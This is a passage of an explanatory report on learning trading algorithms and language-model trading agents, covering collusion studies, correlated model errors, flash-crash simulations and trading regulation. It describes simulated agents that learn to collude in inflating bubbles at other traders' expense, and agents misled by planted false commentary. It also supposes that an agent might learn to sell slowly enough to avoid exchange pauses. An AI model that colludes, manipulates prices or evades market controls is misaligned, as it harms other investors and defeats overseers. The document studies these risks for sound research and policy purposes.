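In the share-buying loop, the agents' profit comes from the trend followers. Suppose buying or selling 1,000 shares moves the price by 1 cent, and trend followers buy 800 shares for every cent the price rises and sell 800 for every cent it falls. Two agents buy 5,000 shares each, at an average of 5 cents above the starting price. The trend followers then buy 40,000 shares, which takes the price to 50 cents above the start. If the agents now sell together, they get an average of 45 cents above the start and make a combined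 $4,000. Their sales set off the same loop downwards, and by the time the price returns to where it began, the trend followers have lost $4,000.

Dou names two obstacles that make this harder to coordinate than holding back on orders. Once a large bubble exists, each agent has an incentive to sell first. In the example, an agent that sells alone gets 47.5 cents above the starting price, but if the trend followers then react before its partner sells, the partner gets only 22.5 cents. And if no large bubble forms, the agents can do little to punish a partner that didn't cooperate. The simulated agents overcame both obstacles with a more complicated set of price triggers, again without communicating.

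The agents converged on these strategies when trend following was strong. More arbitrage would presumably make bubbles less profitable, since arbitrageurs sell when the price is too high. The result depends as much on the other traders in the market as on the agents' skill.

The planning agents made prices swing further than the news justified. This is more worrying than collusion over order sizes, which makes prices less accurate but not necessarily less stable.

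### The incentive to change one's own data

Inflating a price to sell to trend followers is an example of auto-induced distributional shift, the term David Krueger and colleagues used in 2020 for a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. The change can be accidental, as when police patrols distort crime records. But a learning algorithm has an incentive to cause the change if the changed data bring more reward.

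An algorithm that maximises only its immediate reward should have no incentive to act for the sake of better data later. In Dou, Goldstein and Ji's low-noise market, speculators that gave less weight to future profit colluded less. Setting ρ, the weight on future profit, to zero might therefore seem a simple way to prevent collusion.

Krueger and colleagues showed that the incentive can return through another part of the system. Suppose a fund runs many short-sighted trading programs, and every few months copies the most profitable ones and drops the rest. No program plans ahead, but one that happens to move prices in its own favor will do better over those months, so the fund will tend to keep it. In small test environments, they found that an outer learning process of this kind could make programs exploit changes they had caused, and that Q-learning sometimes did too. Their remedy was to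 keep moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner doesn't benefit from its own changes. A fund can easily do this with simulated markets, but it has only one real market to trade in.

### One learner among rational investors

In *Trading against Algorithms*, Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025) study a single large Q-learner that trades a share with fully rational investors. They solve the model mathematically instead of simulating it.

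The learner's behaviour depends on one number, Q, which is its estimate of how much better buying is than selling. Over each short interval,

change in Q = −α × Q × time elapsed + 2α × return

so a good return raises Q, and old experience fades. The learner's demand rises with Q but can't go beyond one share bought or sold. With the responsiveness of demand set to 1 for illustration, the formula is

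demand = (1 − e^(−Q)) / (1 + e^(−Q))

An unexpectedly high dividend gives shareholders a good return, which raises Q. The learner then buys, and its buying raises the price, which adds to the return. For example, if each 1% of return led to enough buying to add another 0.3%, a 1% shock would end up as a 1.4% price rise, by the same arithmetic as the share-buying loop. The loop could also be too strong for prices to settle, so Banerjee and Szydlowski have to restrict the learner's settings to ensure that an equilibrium exists.

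After the jump, the higher price makes the share a worse buy, so later returns are lower, Q drifts back and the learner gradually sells. Returns therefore tend to reverse. The reversal is strongest over intermediate periods, because the learner keeps buying for a while before it starts to sell.

Volatility is highest when the learner is undecided. Under the formula above, the learner buys 0.46 of a share when Q rises from 0 to 1, but only 0.06 when Q rises from 3 to 4, because it already holds almost as much as it can. Volatility also rises with the learner's size and with α. It therefore changes over time even though the news about dividends is equally variable throughout.

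Who profits depends on why the other investors trade. Rational investors can predict the learner's next moves from past prices and make money by trading ahead of them. The learner is easy to exploit because it doesn't allow for its own effect on prices. But if the investors also want to hedge, meaning that they trade to offset risks they face elsewhere, they gain on average and the learner profits too. Suppose most of them want to sell the share. Their selling pushes its price down, the learner finds that buying is profitable, and its buying gives the sellers a better price. Investors who want to buy must compete with the learner and are worse off.

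Banerjee and Szydlowski conclude that blanket limits on algorithmic trading may be misguided, because a learner can raise volatility and still leave investors better off. This is a good reason not to judge a market by volatility alone. But their model has only one learner, so it doesn't address the worry about collusion, and although investors gain on average, those on the learner's side of the market lose. The model also assumes that investors know an unusual amount about the program they are trading against, although the analysis still works if they don't know its exact settings.

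### Many small learners

In *The Limits of AI Trading*, Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) study the opposite extreme, where there are so many learners that none can move the price alone. Their Q-learners have no private information and learn only from prices. Each human trader has a private but imperfect estimate of the asset's value. This study is also theory, not simulation.

Dou, Goldstein and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, learners that begin with different strategies and settings all converge to the strategy of a perfectly rational investor who knows only the price. They herd because they all learn from the same prices, not because they copy one another. Similarly, the funds of August 2007 had found the same patterns in the same historical data.

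One of the conditions is that the feedback from the learners' own trading is weak enough. If s measures how sensitive a strategy's expected profit is to what the other learners do, and τ measures how much each learner explores, the proof requires

4s / τ < 1

The ratio works like the gain of a feedback loop or the factor εβ/γ in the theory of retraining. Exploration lowers the ratio because learners that still choose partly at random don't all change their behavior at the same time.

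As more learners adopt the strategy, their combined trades use up the opportunity, and the profit per learner falls towards zero. Two big speculators can protect their profits by trading less, but among a thousand small ones, no single learner is large enough for its own restraint to matter.

In this model, the most sophisticated human traders always earn more than the learners. They use both their own information and the price, and they expect the learners to be watching that price. Even naive traders, who use their own information but learn nothing from the price, earn more than the learners when noise trading is heavy. In the example that Dou, Goldstein and colleagues plot, they are certain to do so once the standard deviation of noise trading passes 0.3, where the asset's own standard deviation is 1. With little noise, the learners beat naive traders only if the humans' information is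 neither very good nor very bad. Humans with very good information don't need the price, and when their information is very bad, the price contains little for the learners to learn.

The humans' advantage comes partly from the model's assumptions, which give them information that the learners can't get. A real trading program that reads company reports and news would have some of that information too.

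### Market makers that learn

Learning programs can also set prices instead of taking them. Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo put Q-learning market makers into the Glosten–Milgrom model, where some customers know what the share is worth. According to Banerjee and Szydlowski's summary, a learning market maker adapts to adverse selection but charges more than the competitive price.

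In the earlier example of a share worth $90 or $110, a market maker breaks even by asking $102. If it asked $103 instead and the same customers still bought, it would lose $7 on 60% of its sales and gain $13 on the other 40%, for an average profit of $1. A competitor could undercut it at $102.50 and still make money. A learning market maker might fail to do so because, after a few sales to informed customers, the lower price looks worse than it is and the program stops testing it. Simulated speculators give up large orders for the same reason.

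In Dou, Goldstein and Ji's main experiments, the market maker tries only to price accurately and limit its inventory, not to profit from its position in this way. They report that the speculators still collude when the market maker uses Q-learning.

### From simulations to real markets

Dou, Goldstein and Ji call their study a qualitative "proof-of-concept demonstration". Goldstein goes further in the later summary, arguing that the results are quite credible for real markets because an algorithm, unlike a human volunteer, doesn't know whether it is in an experiment. That is true of a Q-learner, but the same algorithm may still behave differently in a different market, and the simulated market leaves out a great deal, including rivals who come and go and values that carry over from one day to the next.

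Professional traders may use a more sophisticated algorithm, and whether that matters depends on the mechanism. Better learning weakens the bias from bad luck, as the results for different values of α show. But price triggers got stronger when Dou, Goldstein and Ji let the programs observe more, such as earlier prices and order flows, and the planning agents learned something worse than the simple ones did. So more capable programs won't necessarily compete more.

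The two speculators in the main experiments also use identical settings, which may make it easier for them to fall into step. Dou, Goldstein and Ji checked this by giving them different values of α. In the low-noise market, each speculator's Δ stayed between about 0.3 and 0.8 for every combination of four values. Both were still Q-learners with the same table of situations and the same 15 order sizes, however, and two rival firms would probably differ in more than one setting. (Firms that build their traders on the same language model may be more alike.)

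Training time is a more serious problem. In workshop slides with the same title as the paper, Yang (2025) describes the subject as how the programs behave "once learning has stabilized". Dou, Goldstein and Ji waited until no speculator's strategy had changed for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and about 50 billion rounds in total. At one round per second during US trading hours, that would take between three and more than 8,000 years. At one per millisecond, the fastest runs would finish within a day and the slowest would take over eight years, and the market would have to stay the same throughout.

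A firm could avoid the wait by training its program in a simulator, as Dou, Goldstein and Ji did, using 400 processor cores for at most six hours per experiment. But the program would have learned the price impact and rival behaviour that the simulator's designers built in. Nobody yet knows how much of the collusion would remain if two firms trained their programs separately and the programs first traded against each other in a real market.

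## Language-model traders: do they act alike?

A Q-learning program learns from scratch and needs millions of rounds to settle on a strategy, whereas a language model can trade immediately because it was trained on a great deal of text about markets. But rival firms can build their traders on the same model, or on models trained on much the same text. Those traders might then buy and sell at the same moments, even if they have never interacted in a market.

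### How such an agent works

A language-model trading agent works in a cycle, which Xia, You and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies. The agent collects prices and news, looks up its notes on earlier trades, reasons about what to do and sends an order. Then it sees how the market responds and starts again. Early designs used one model with a memory, according to Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*. Later ones imitate a trading firm, with analyst, researcher, trader and risk roles that debate before each trade. This reading and writing is slow. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, timed one popular design at over four minutes per decision.

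The weights usually stay fixed while the agent trades. Most builders rent a model from a company such as OpenAI or Google and can't change its weights, so the agent adapts through what it reads. Some developers, however, use reinforcement learning to tune a model on trading profits. The company that hosts a model can also update it, as Ren and colleagues point out, so a firm may not be running the version it tested. One update could change the behaviour of many firms' agents on the same day.

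An agent with fixed weights can still be in a feedback loop, because it reads prices that it and other agents have moved. Suppose it buys after good news, the price rises 3%, and it writes a note that buying on good news works. If the price rose because other agents bought on the same news, the note reflects their behaviour rather than the value of the news, but the agent will still rely on it next time.

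Memory can also spread one error over several trades. Ren and colleagues give an invented example in which an agent reads a false headline on day 1 and stores the belief that a company's outlook is good. It then buys shares on day 3 and again on day 5.

### Measuring agreement

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between an asset's price and its fair value, the recent trend, the volatility and the opinions of analysts. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers. They then split each trade into two parts:

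trade = λ × (fair value − price) + r

The first part of the trade pushes the price towards fair value, and λ measures how strongly the model responds to the gap between the two. The rest of the trade is r. For example, if a share is worth $120 and costs $100, a model with a λ of 1.2 buys 24 shares because of the gap. If it buys 30, r is 6.

Ross and colleagues measured how closely the r values of seven models moved together across the scenarios, comparing the models in all 21 possible pairs. The correlation was higher in pairs that scored higher on general tests unrelated to trading. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. A firm that avoids its rival's supplier might therefore gain little diversity if both firms choose a top model.

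I would trust the finding about capability more than the one about companies.

The paper lists two models from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three same-company pairs, enough to detect only a large effect. Ross and colleagues also cite a study of more than 350 models that found about 60% agreement on wrong answers and attributed it to shared architectures. The capability result has weaknesses too. The 21 pairs aren't independent evidence because each model appears in six of them, and a weak model that answers erratically will correlate poorly with every other model.

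Nor is r always a mistake. It includes responses to the trend and to analysts' opinions, some of which may be sensible.

### Why more agents don't cancel the error

If each agent's r were independent, one agent's excess buying would offset another's excess selling, and a large enough crowd would have almost no error. With correlation, part of the error remains. For N agents whose r has variance σ² and average correlation ρ,

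variance of the average r = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the number of agents, N, grows. The second term, ρσ², doesn't depend on N, so the total can't fall below it. In Ross and colleagues' data, σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010, which makes ρ about 0.48.

| Agents | Variance if independent | Variance with the measured correlation | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
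| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.000021 | 0.0100 | 2.1 |

Agents' errors cancel only slightly better with 1,000 agents than with 10. With any number of agents, they cancel no better than the errors of about two independent agents (the limit is 1/ρ). Wang and Saxena cite a similar result from a prediction market, where ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

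A better model could still lower the floor if σ² falls enough to offset the rise in ρ. If ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.5 while σ² falls from 0.030 to 0.015, the floor drops from 0.009 to 0.0075. If σ² falls only to 0.021, the floor rises to 0.0105. Ross and colleagues show that ρ rises with capability, but they give one floor for all seven models together, so they haven't shown that the floor rises too.

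### Accurate prices, until the news is wrong

Ross and colleagues then ran a simulated market for a single asset. Its fair value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Some traders bought and sold at random. The others were copies of one language model. Each copy received recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of fair value.

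As language models replaced random traders, the tracking error (the average distance between price and fair value) fell steadily for all three models tested. With no random traders left, the error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini, the least capable of the three, had the lowest error because it placed the largest orders for a given gap between price and fair value. Acting alike helped here because the agents had a good estimate of fair value and all pushed the price towards it.

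In the next experiment, every agent also read eight pieces of market commentary each round. When the commentary was mixed and generic, prices still tracked fair value better than with random traders alone. In the other version, all eight pieces claimed that the estimate of fair value was 25% to 30% too high, and told the agents to trade on the lower figure. An agent that does so values an asset worth 120 at only about 92 to 96, so it sells at 100 when it should buy.

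The tracking error now rose as language models replaced random traders, and with no random traders left it was five to seven times the level for random traders alone. Every order had pushed the price in the right direction when the commentary was mixed, but with false commentary only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did.

The test was harsh because the false commentary was unanimous, never stopped, and came with an instruction. The comparison also favors the random traders, which can't be misled because they don't read the commentary. Human investors with the same eight sources might have done badly too, but the study didn't include any.

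Reading the same information can also make agents act alike, apart from any effect of shared training. In Ross and colleagues' mathematical analysis, mixing models from different families removes the correlation due to each family's training but not the correlation due to common information. Similarly, the funds of August 2007 had built their models separately but ended up with similar holdings.

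### How many agents make a crash

Wang and Saxena's agents saw recent prices, their own profit or loss and sometimes a headline, but had no estimate of fair value. The researchers first asked three models what they would do with 300 shares in 108 situations. When an unsourced headline reported that the company was under investigation, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash always sold, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares.

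Without the headline, the models differed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a steep fall if it was already losing money, while Gemini often bought after a fall if it wasn't losing money.

Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in a share worth $100. Up to 800 agents traded using the probabilities measured for one of the models, and each decided what to do every four minutes. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100. A fall of at least 5% counted as a flash crash.

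| DeepSeek agents | Runs that crashed after the false headline |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 | 100% |

The results for the other two models were within 8 percentage points of these. Together, the 200 agents hold 60,000 shares, which is surprisingly few given that the same market fell only 2.6% during a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes.

Speed explains part of the difference. The other traders buy 4,800 shares a minute for every dollar the price is below $100, so a steady sale of 12,000 shares a minute should lower the price by about $2.50. If 200 agents sell everything within four minutes, they sell 15,000 shares a minute, which should lower the price by about $3. The rest of the fall comes from bunching. Each agent sells its whole holding in one order, and the simulated market becomes less liquid as prices become more volatile. When the agents split each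 sale into four orders, 200 of them never caused a crash, nor did they when liquidity stayed constant.

Agents could also amplify a price fall that had another cause. With 300 DeepSeek agents, an otherwise harmless sale of 120,000 shares led to a flash crash in 94% of runs. Luna's agents did not amplify the fall because they ignored price changes.

### Which controls helped

The table gives the average deepest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents. The large sale, 220,000 shares in five minutes, produces a fall about as deep as the one in May 2010.

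| | False headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | Sale of 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange's trading pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Agent stops after losing 3% | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange's trading pause is modelled on the one US exchanges use for large stocks. It starts only if the price reaches a band 5% from its average over the previous five minutes and stays there for 15 seconds. The agents' sales arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price, and the pause never started in 300 runs with the headline.

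The order freeze worked best. It blocks new orders from the agents for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall, without waiting for the language model's output. But it also stopped 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times an hour when there was no shock.

The loss limit worked only because it stopped the agent from trading. When Wang and Saxena instead made agents sell their shares after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past the limit, as in a cryptocurrency liquidation cascade.

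A population of 200 agents that mixed all three models still crashed the market in 92% of runs with the headline, because all three models sell in response to it. Varying the agents' timing helped more. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs rather than in every run, but 600 agents still caused one in 97%.

These agent counts apply to a thinly traded share. In a market ten times deeper, it took about 3,000 agents to have the same effect as 300 in the thin one. In most runs, the agents followed a table of probabilities instead of a live model. But Wang and Saxena also had Luna make each decision during the ten minutes after the headline, using prices its own agents had already moved. In those runs, 200 agents crashed the market 9 times out of 10, the same as with the table.

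### Models that ignored the crowd

Hansen and Lee (2025), economists at the Federal Reserve, reached a more reassuring result in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They gave four language models from 2024 and early 2025 the task from a 2009 experiment by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an imaginary asset. The asset is worth either 0 or 100. Eight traders take turns, and each sees the earlier trades and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The price adjusts after every trade.

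In one version, everybody knows there is news about the asset, and traders always do best by following their own signals. In the other, the party setting the price isn't sure there is any news and adjusts the price too little, so a trader can do better by copying earlier traders.

| | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal, news certain | 46% | 61% |
| Followed own signal, news uncertain | 51% | 97% |
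| Followed the crowd regardless of signal, news certain | 5% | 0% |
| Followed the crowd regardless of signal, news uncertain | 6% | 0% |

Some of this independence was a mistake. In an example from Hansen and Lee's later slides on the study (2026), the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 30 from its bad signal alone and chose to sell. In the experiment's model, each purchase multiplies the odds of a high value by about 2.26 and a sale cancels one purchase, so the earlier trades implied odds of 11.5 to 1. A bad signal multiplies them by 3/7, leaving 4.9 to 1. The asset was therefore worth 83 on average, and selling it at 62 would lose 21.

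When Hansen and Lee told the models in which situations copying would be profitable, the models followed the crowd in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A firm that tunes its agents for profit may therefore cause them to herd again.

The signal's colour also affected all the models. They followed the signal 99% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad news. When the colours were swapped, they followed it 51% of the time and did the opposite of what it indicated in 25% of decisions. An association learned from ordinary text could lead many agents to make the same error at once.

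### Why the experiments disagree

The results are compatible, since Hansen and Lee count only copying as herding, while the agents in the other two studies act alike because they respond in the same way to the same information. In Hansen and Lee's version with uncertain news, Claude 3.5 always followed its private signal. If a thousand copies each got their own signal, about 700 would trade in the right direction and 300 in the wrong one. If they all got the same signal, they would all trade the same way, with a 30% chance that all of them were wrong.

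Much therefore depends on how much private information real agents have. A large fund may buy data that its rivals lack. Agents that trade for small investors probably read mostly the same prices and headlines, so their situation is closer to the one that Ross and colleagues, and Wang and Saxena, studied.

Simulated markets give mixed results on bubbles too. Hansen and Lee cite an experiment by Henning and colleagues in which language models kept prices close to fundamental value. Those agents knew the expected dividends and interest rates, so they could calculate that value. In another simulated auction, the agents expected recent price changes to continue, as people often do, and bubbles formed. Changing the prompt made the bubbles larger or smaller. Wang and Saxena also cite language-model traders that formed bubbles on a simulated social network. None of these markets alone shows that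 language models in general cause or prevent bubbles.

### Contests with real money

Historical tests are even less reliable for a language model than for other trading programs, because its training data may describe what happened next. Ren and colleagues cite *Profit Mirage*, a study in which trading agents' risk-adjusted returns fell by 51% to 62% when the test covered a period after the models' training data ended. A live contest avoids this problem.

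The best-known trading contest for language models is Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 started in October 2025. In its first round, six models each traded cryptocurrency futures on Hyperliquid with $10,000 of real money. Two made a profit and four lost money. With six accounts and a few weeks of trading, luck could easily explain the ranking.

The final balances also don't show whether the models acted alike. Suppose two agents bet at the same moment that the same price will rise, one with a leverage of 2 and the other with 15. A 7% fall costs the first 14% of its money and wipes out the second. To measure agreement, researchers would have to compare the timing and direction of the trades.

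These accounts are too small for the contest to measure price impact. At 10x leverage, a $10,000 account can place a $100,000 order. In the worst half-hour of the October 2025 crash, $100 million of forced sales on the same exchange lowered the price by about 0.33%. If impact grows with the square root of order size, a $100,000 order would have moved the price by about 0.01%, too little to distinguish from ordinary movements. The contest therefore tests how the models trade when their trades barely move the price. It can't show what would happen if thousands of larger accounts followed the same model, which is the gap between historical and deployment risk that Schmitt describes.

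### Who uses them in late 2026

Large investment firms use a lot of AI but rarely let it trade by itself. InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* reports that 55% of the 131 asset managers surveyed by the consultancy Mercer in early 2026 used AI in at least one investment process, but mostly as an assistant. In November, *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported that nearly half of the firms in another survey had generative AI in production. The same month, traders told Risk.net that autonomous trading agents were a long way off, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*).

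Those traders have an interest in saying so, but the surveys support their claim. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that firms use AI mainly for internal operations, though 81% of respondents expected agentic AI to be meaningfully achieved by 2030. Burges Salmon, in *An eye on AI in financial services*, reports that about 21% of financial firms have taken agents past the pilot stage, but suspects that most of these are financial technology companies with narrow products. Even these figures may be too high. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise readers to be sceptical of adoption claims because the industry has no clear definition of adoption.

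People may also switch the machines off when markets become volatile. In The TRADE's *Human traders remain relevant in an AI-driven world, experts say*, Eden Simmer, head of global equity trading at the asset manager Pimco, described this as the first thing to do. Switching off an agent that is selling would stop its sales, but if many firms switched off agents that were buying, the market would lose buyers, as it did when market makers' systems paused in May 2010.

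Small investors have moved faster. Robinhood, an American broker, reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. In cryptocurrency, the head of the analytics company Nansen told Fortune that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028 (Ang, 2026, *Who's trading your crypto?*).

In Wang and Saxena's simulations, 1,500 agents were enough to crash a market five times deeper than their main one. They note that this would be about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts. Those accounts would all have to hold the same share and act on the same model's decisions. Judging how close the real market is to that would require knowing which models the accounts use, what they hold and how much they trade, as well as how many there are.

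## Existing rules for trading algorithms and for systems that keep learning

Trading firms already have to limit what their software can do, whether or not it learns. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its limits failed. Its software followed fixed instructions, so the case is evidence only about controls on automated trading in general. Other rules cover systems that keep changing after approval, but they mostly don't apply to trading.

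### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS order router split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the router still contained old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

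In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on its router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August. Knight meant to delete the old Power Peg code, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. But a technician didn't install the new code on one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the programme began, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which no longer had a way to stop.

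In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion of short positions. In 37 of the stocks, it did more than half of all the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. While the router kept running, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

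### Controls that didn't stop the orders

The SEC adopted rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The rule covers brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. They must have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. They must review the controls every year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply.

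Knight had several controls that might have looked adequate on paper.

| What Knight had | Why it didn't help |
|---|---|
| A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up | Knight hadn't linked the limit to anything that could block orders |
| A screen that showed positions after each trade | It gave no alerts, didn't display the limits and ran late when trading was heavy |
| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | The cap didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had |
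| 97 automatic e-mails before the market opened, with the error "Power Peg disabled" | Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them |
| Regular reviews of its controls | The reviews never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned |
| A certificate signed by the chief executive in March 2012 | It certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied |

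Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute. At that rate, a firm-wide limit of $200 million linked to the router would have stopped the orders after about 80 seconds. If losses had grown in proportion to positions, Knight would have lost about $14 million. One of its trading groups already had some strategies that shut down automatically at a loss limit.

Knight also had a warning the previous October, when one of its desks mistakenly quoted prices based on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but didn't consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

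The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, in its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### Price bands

Unlike the market access rule, which applies to each broker separately, price bands limit everyone who trades a share. After the crash of May 2010, US exchanges began to pause trading in individual shares after sharp price moves. In 2013 they started to replace those pauses with limit up-limit down. Under this system, the exchanges set a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes and refuse trades outside it. For most shares priced above $3, the band is 5% either way for large companies and 10% for others. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes on every exchange.

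Limit up-limit down price bands would have prevented the trades one day in May 2010 in which some people sold shares in large companies for a cent. A limit up-limit down pause stops both buying and selling, as did the pause that ended the E-mini's fall that day.

But the band moves with the price, so a share can fall a long way without triggering a pause if it falls steadily. Suppose a share falls by 1% a minute. Its five-minute average is roughly the price of two and a half minutes ago, so the current price is only about 2.5% below the average. With a 5% band, the share could lose 10% in ten minutes without a pause. It would have to fall by about 2% a minute to reach the band. For the same reason, the simulated pause in Wang and Saxena's market never started after the false headline. A learning agent that lost money whenever trading paused might learn to sell just slowly enough to avoid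 a pause.

### Testing, monitoring and the kill switch

The EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, covers more of the software's life cycle. It has applied since 2018, and the UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU. Firms must test an algorithm away from the live market, then release it with limits on what it can trade. They must monitor it in real time while it runs and generate alerts within five seconds of a problem. Once a year, they must assess their own systems and write a validation report.

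Firms also need a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their outstanding orders. This limits further damage but doesn't undo completed trades. If Knight had stopped its router after ten minutes, it would still have held about $1.5 billion of unwanted positions. Even in five seconds, the router made about 7,400 trades on average.

For this reason, the blocks that act before an order leaves the firm matter more than the alerts. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) sets out what the EU's markets regulator expects of them. A firm must set hard limits on the price, value and volume of orders, on the number of messages it sends, and on how often a strategy can repeat itself. Traders must not be able to override these limits on their own. ESMA also expects firms to limit the volume or value of both the parent order and each child order. Knight's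 trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on single orders wouldn't have caught them.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) checked how well firms follow the standard. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Testing was less consistent. Some firms put considerable resources into simulations, while others used simulations that were unsophisticated or covered few market conditions. The FCA required two firms to formally attest to their compliance, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

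RTS 6 requires firms to test that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages or trades from the previous six months. Passing this test shows that the software won't fail when the market is busy, but not that it will trade sensibly. The algorithm that sold 75,000 E-minis in 2010 kept working throughout the crash and contributed to it by doing so.

### Material changes in an agent that updates daily

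RTS 6 requires new tests after every material change to an algorithm. For conventional software, a firm can usually tell when that has happened, because a programmer has edited the code. Most firms in the FCA's review had a clear definition of a material change, though some hadn't written one down.

ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, its risks or its compliance with the rules. It lists "retraining or modifying machine learning components" among the changes after which firms should consider retesting. An agent that retrains after every trading day would then need about 250 rounds of testing a year. That is feasible if the tests are automated, as Cursor's are for a coding model it updates about every five hours, but not if a committee has to approve each version. An agent that updates its weights after every trade has no separate versions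 to test.

A firm could try to avoid this by treating each update as too small to count. ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose the share-buying agent starts at 800 shares for each 1-cent rise, and a nightly update raises this multiplier by 0.5%. After 45 trading days the multiplier passes 1,000, where the agent's loop starts to run away. A firm that compared each version with the previous night's would see only a 0.5% change each time. If it compared each version with the last one it had fully tested, and retested after a change of 10%, it would stop for a test on day 20, with the multiplier at about 884.

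Language-model traders fit the definition even less well. An agent with fixed weights can change its behaviour by writing a note in its memory. If every note that may alter its trading counts as a material change, the agent needs new tests almost continuously, but if notes don't count, it can change a great deal without any. The company that supplies the model may also update it. ESMA holds the trading firm fully responsible for algorithms it buys or rents, and expects the firm's contracts to provide enough information to show compliance. A firm that rents a model through an ordinary commercial contract may find it hard to get that information.

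ESMA's guidance is more specific about learning systems than the law. ESMA notes that neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II, the EU law behind it, specifically addresses AI. ESMA (2026) describes the briefing as non-binding in its announcement, so the examples in it show what supervisors are likely to expect but create no new duties for firms.

### What a test on past data can certify

A firm that tests every version may still be running the wrong test. Some firms in the FCA's review ran their algorithms on data from past periods of market stress, and the FCA commends those that add new episodes promptly. These replays are useful for checking how an algorithm reacts to prices it didn't cause, but they can't show how it reacts to price changes it causes, because the recorded prices stay the same whatever the algorithm does.

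Suppose a firm tests the agent that buys 1,200 shares for each 1-cent rise. The recorded price rises by 1 cent and then stays flat. The agent buys 1,200 shares and stops, because the recorded price doesn't respond to its purchase. In a live market, its purchases would keep growing. Schmitt proved that a firm could not learn this from data recorded before the agent traded, however much it had.

RTS 6 also requires firms to release algorithms gradually, and the FCA found firms doing this with small pilot trades that they examined closely. These pilots provide evidence about price impact, especially if the firm varies the order sizes at random. But they can't directly show what happens when the algorithm trades at full size. Their results also apply to the version that made the trades, and become outdated if the agent keeps learning or its rivals respond to it.

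Tests on past data can certify that an algorithm sends valid orders, that its blocks work and that it behaves as intended at given prices, but not that prices will stay within the tested range once the algorithm is trading.

### The AI Act's rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which possibly biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. They must also take measures against any loops that remain.

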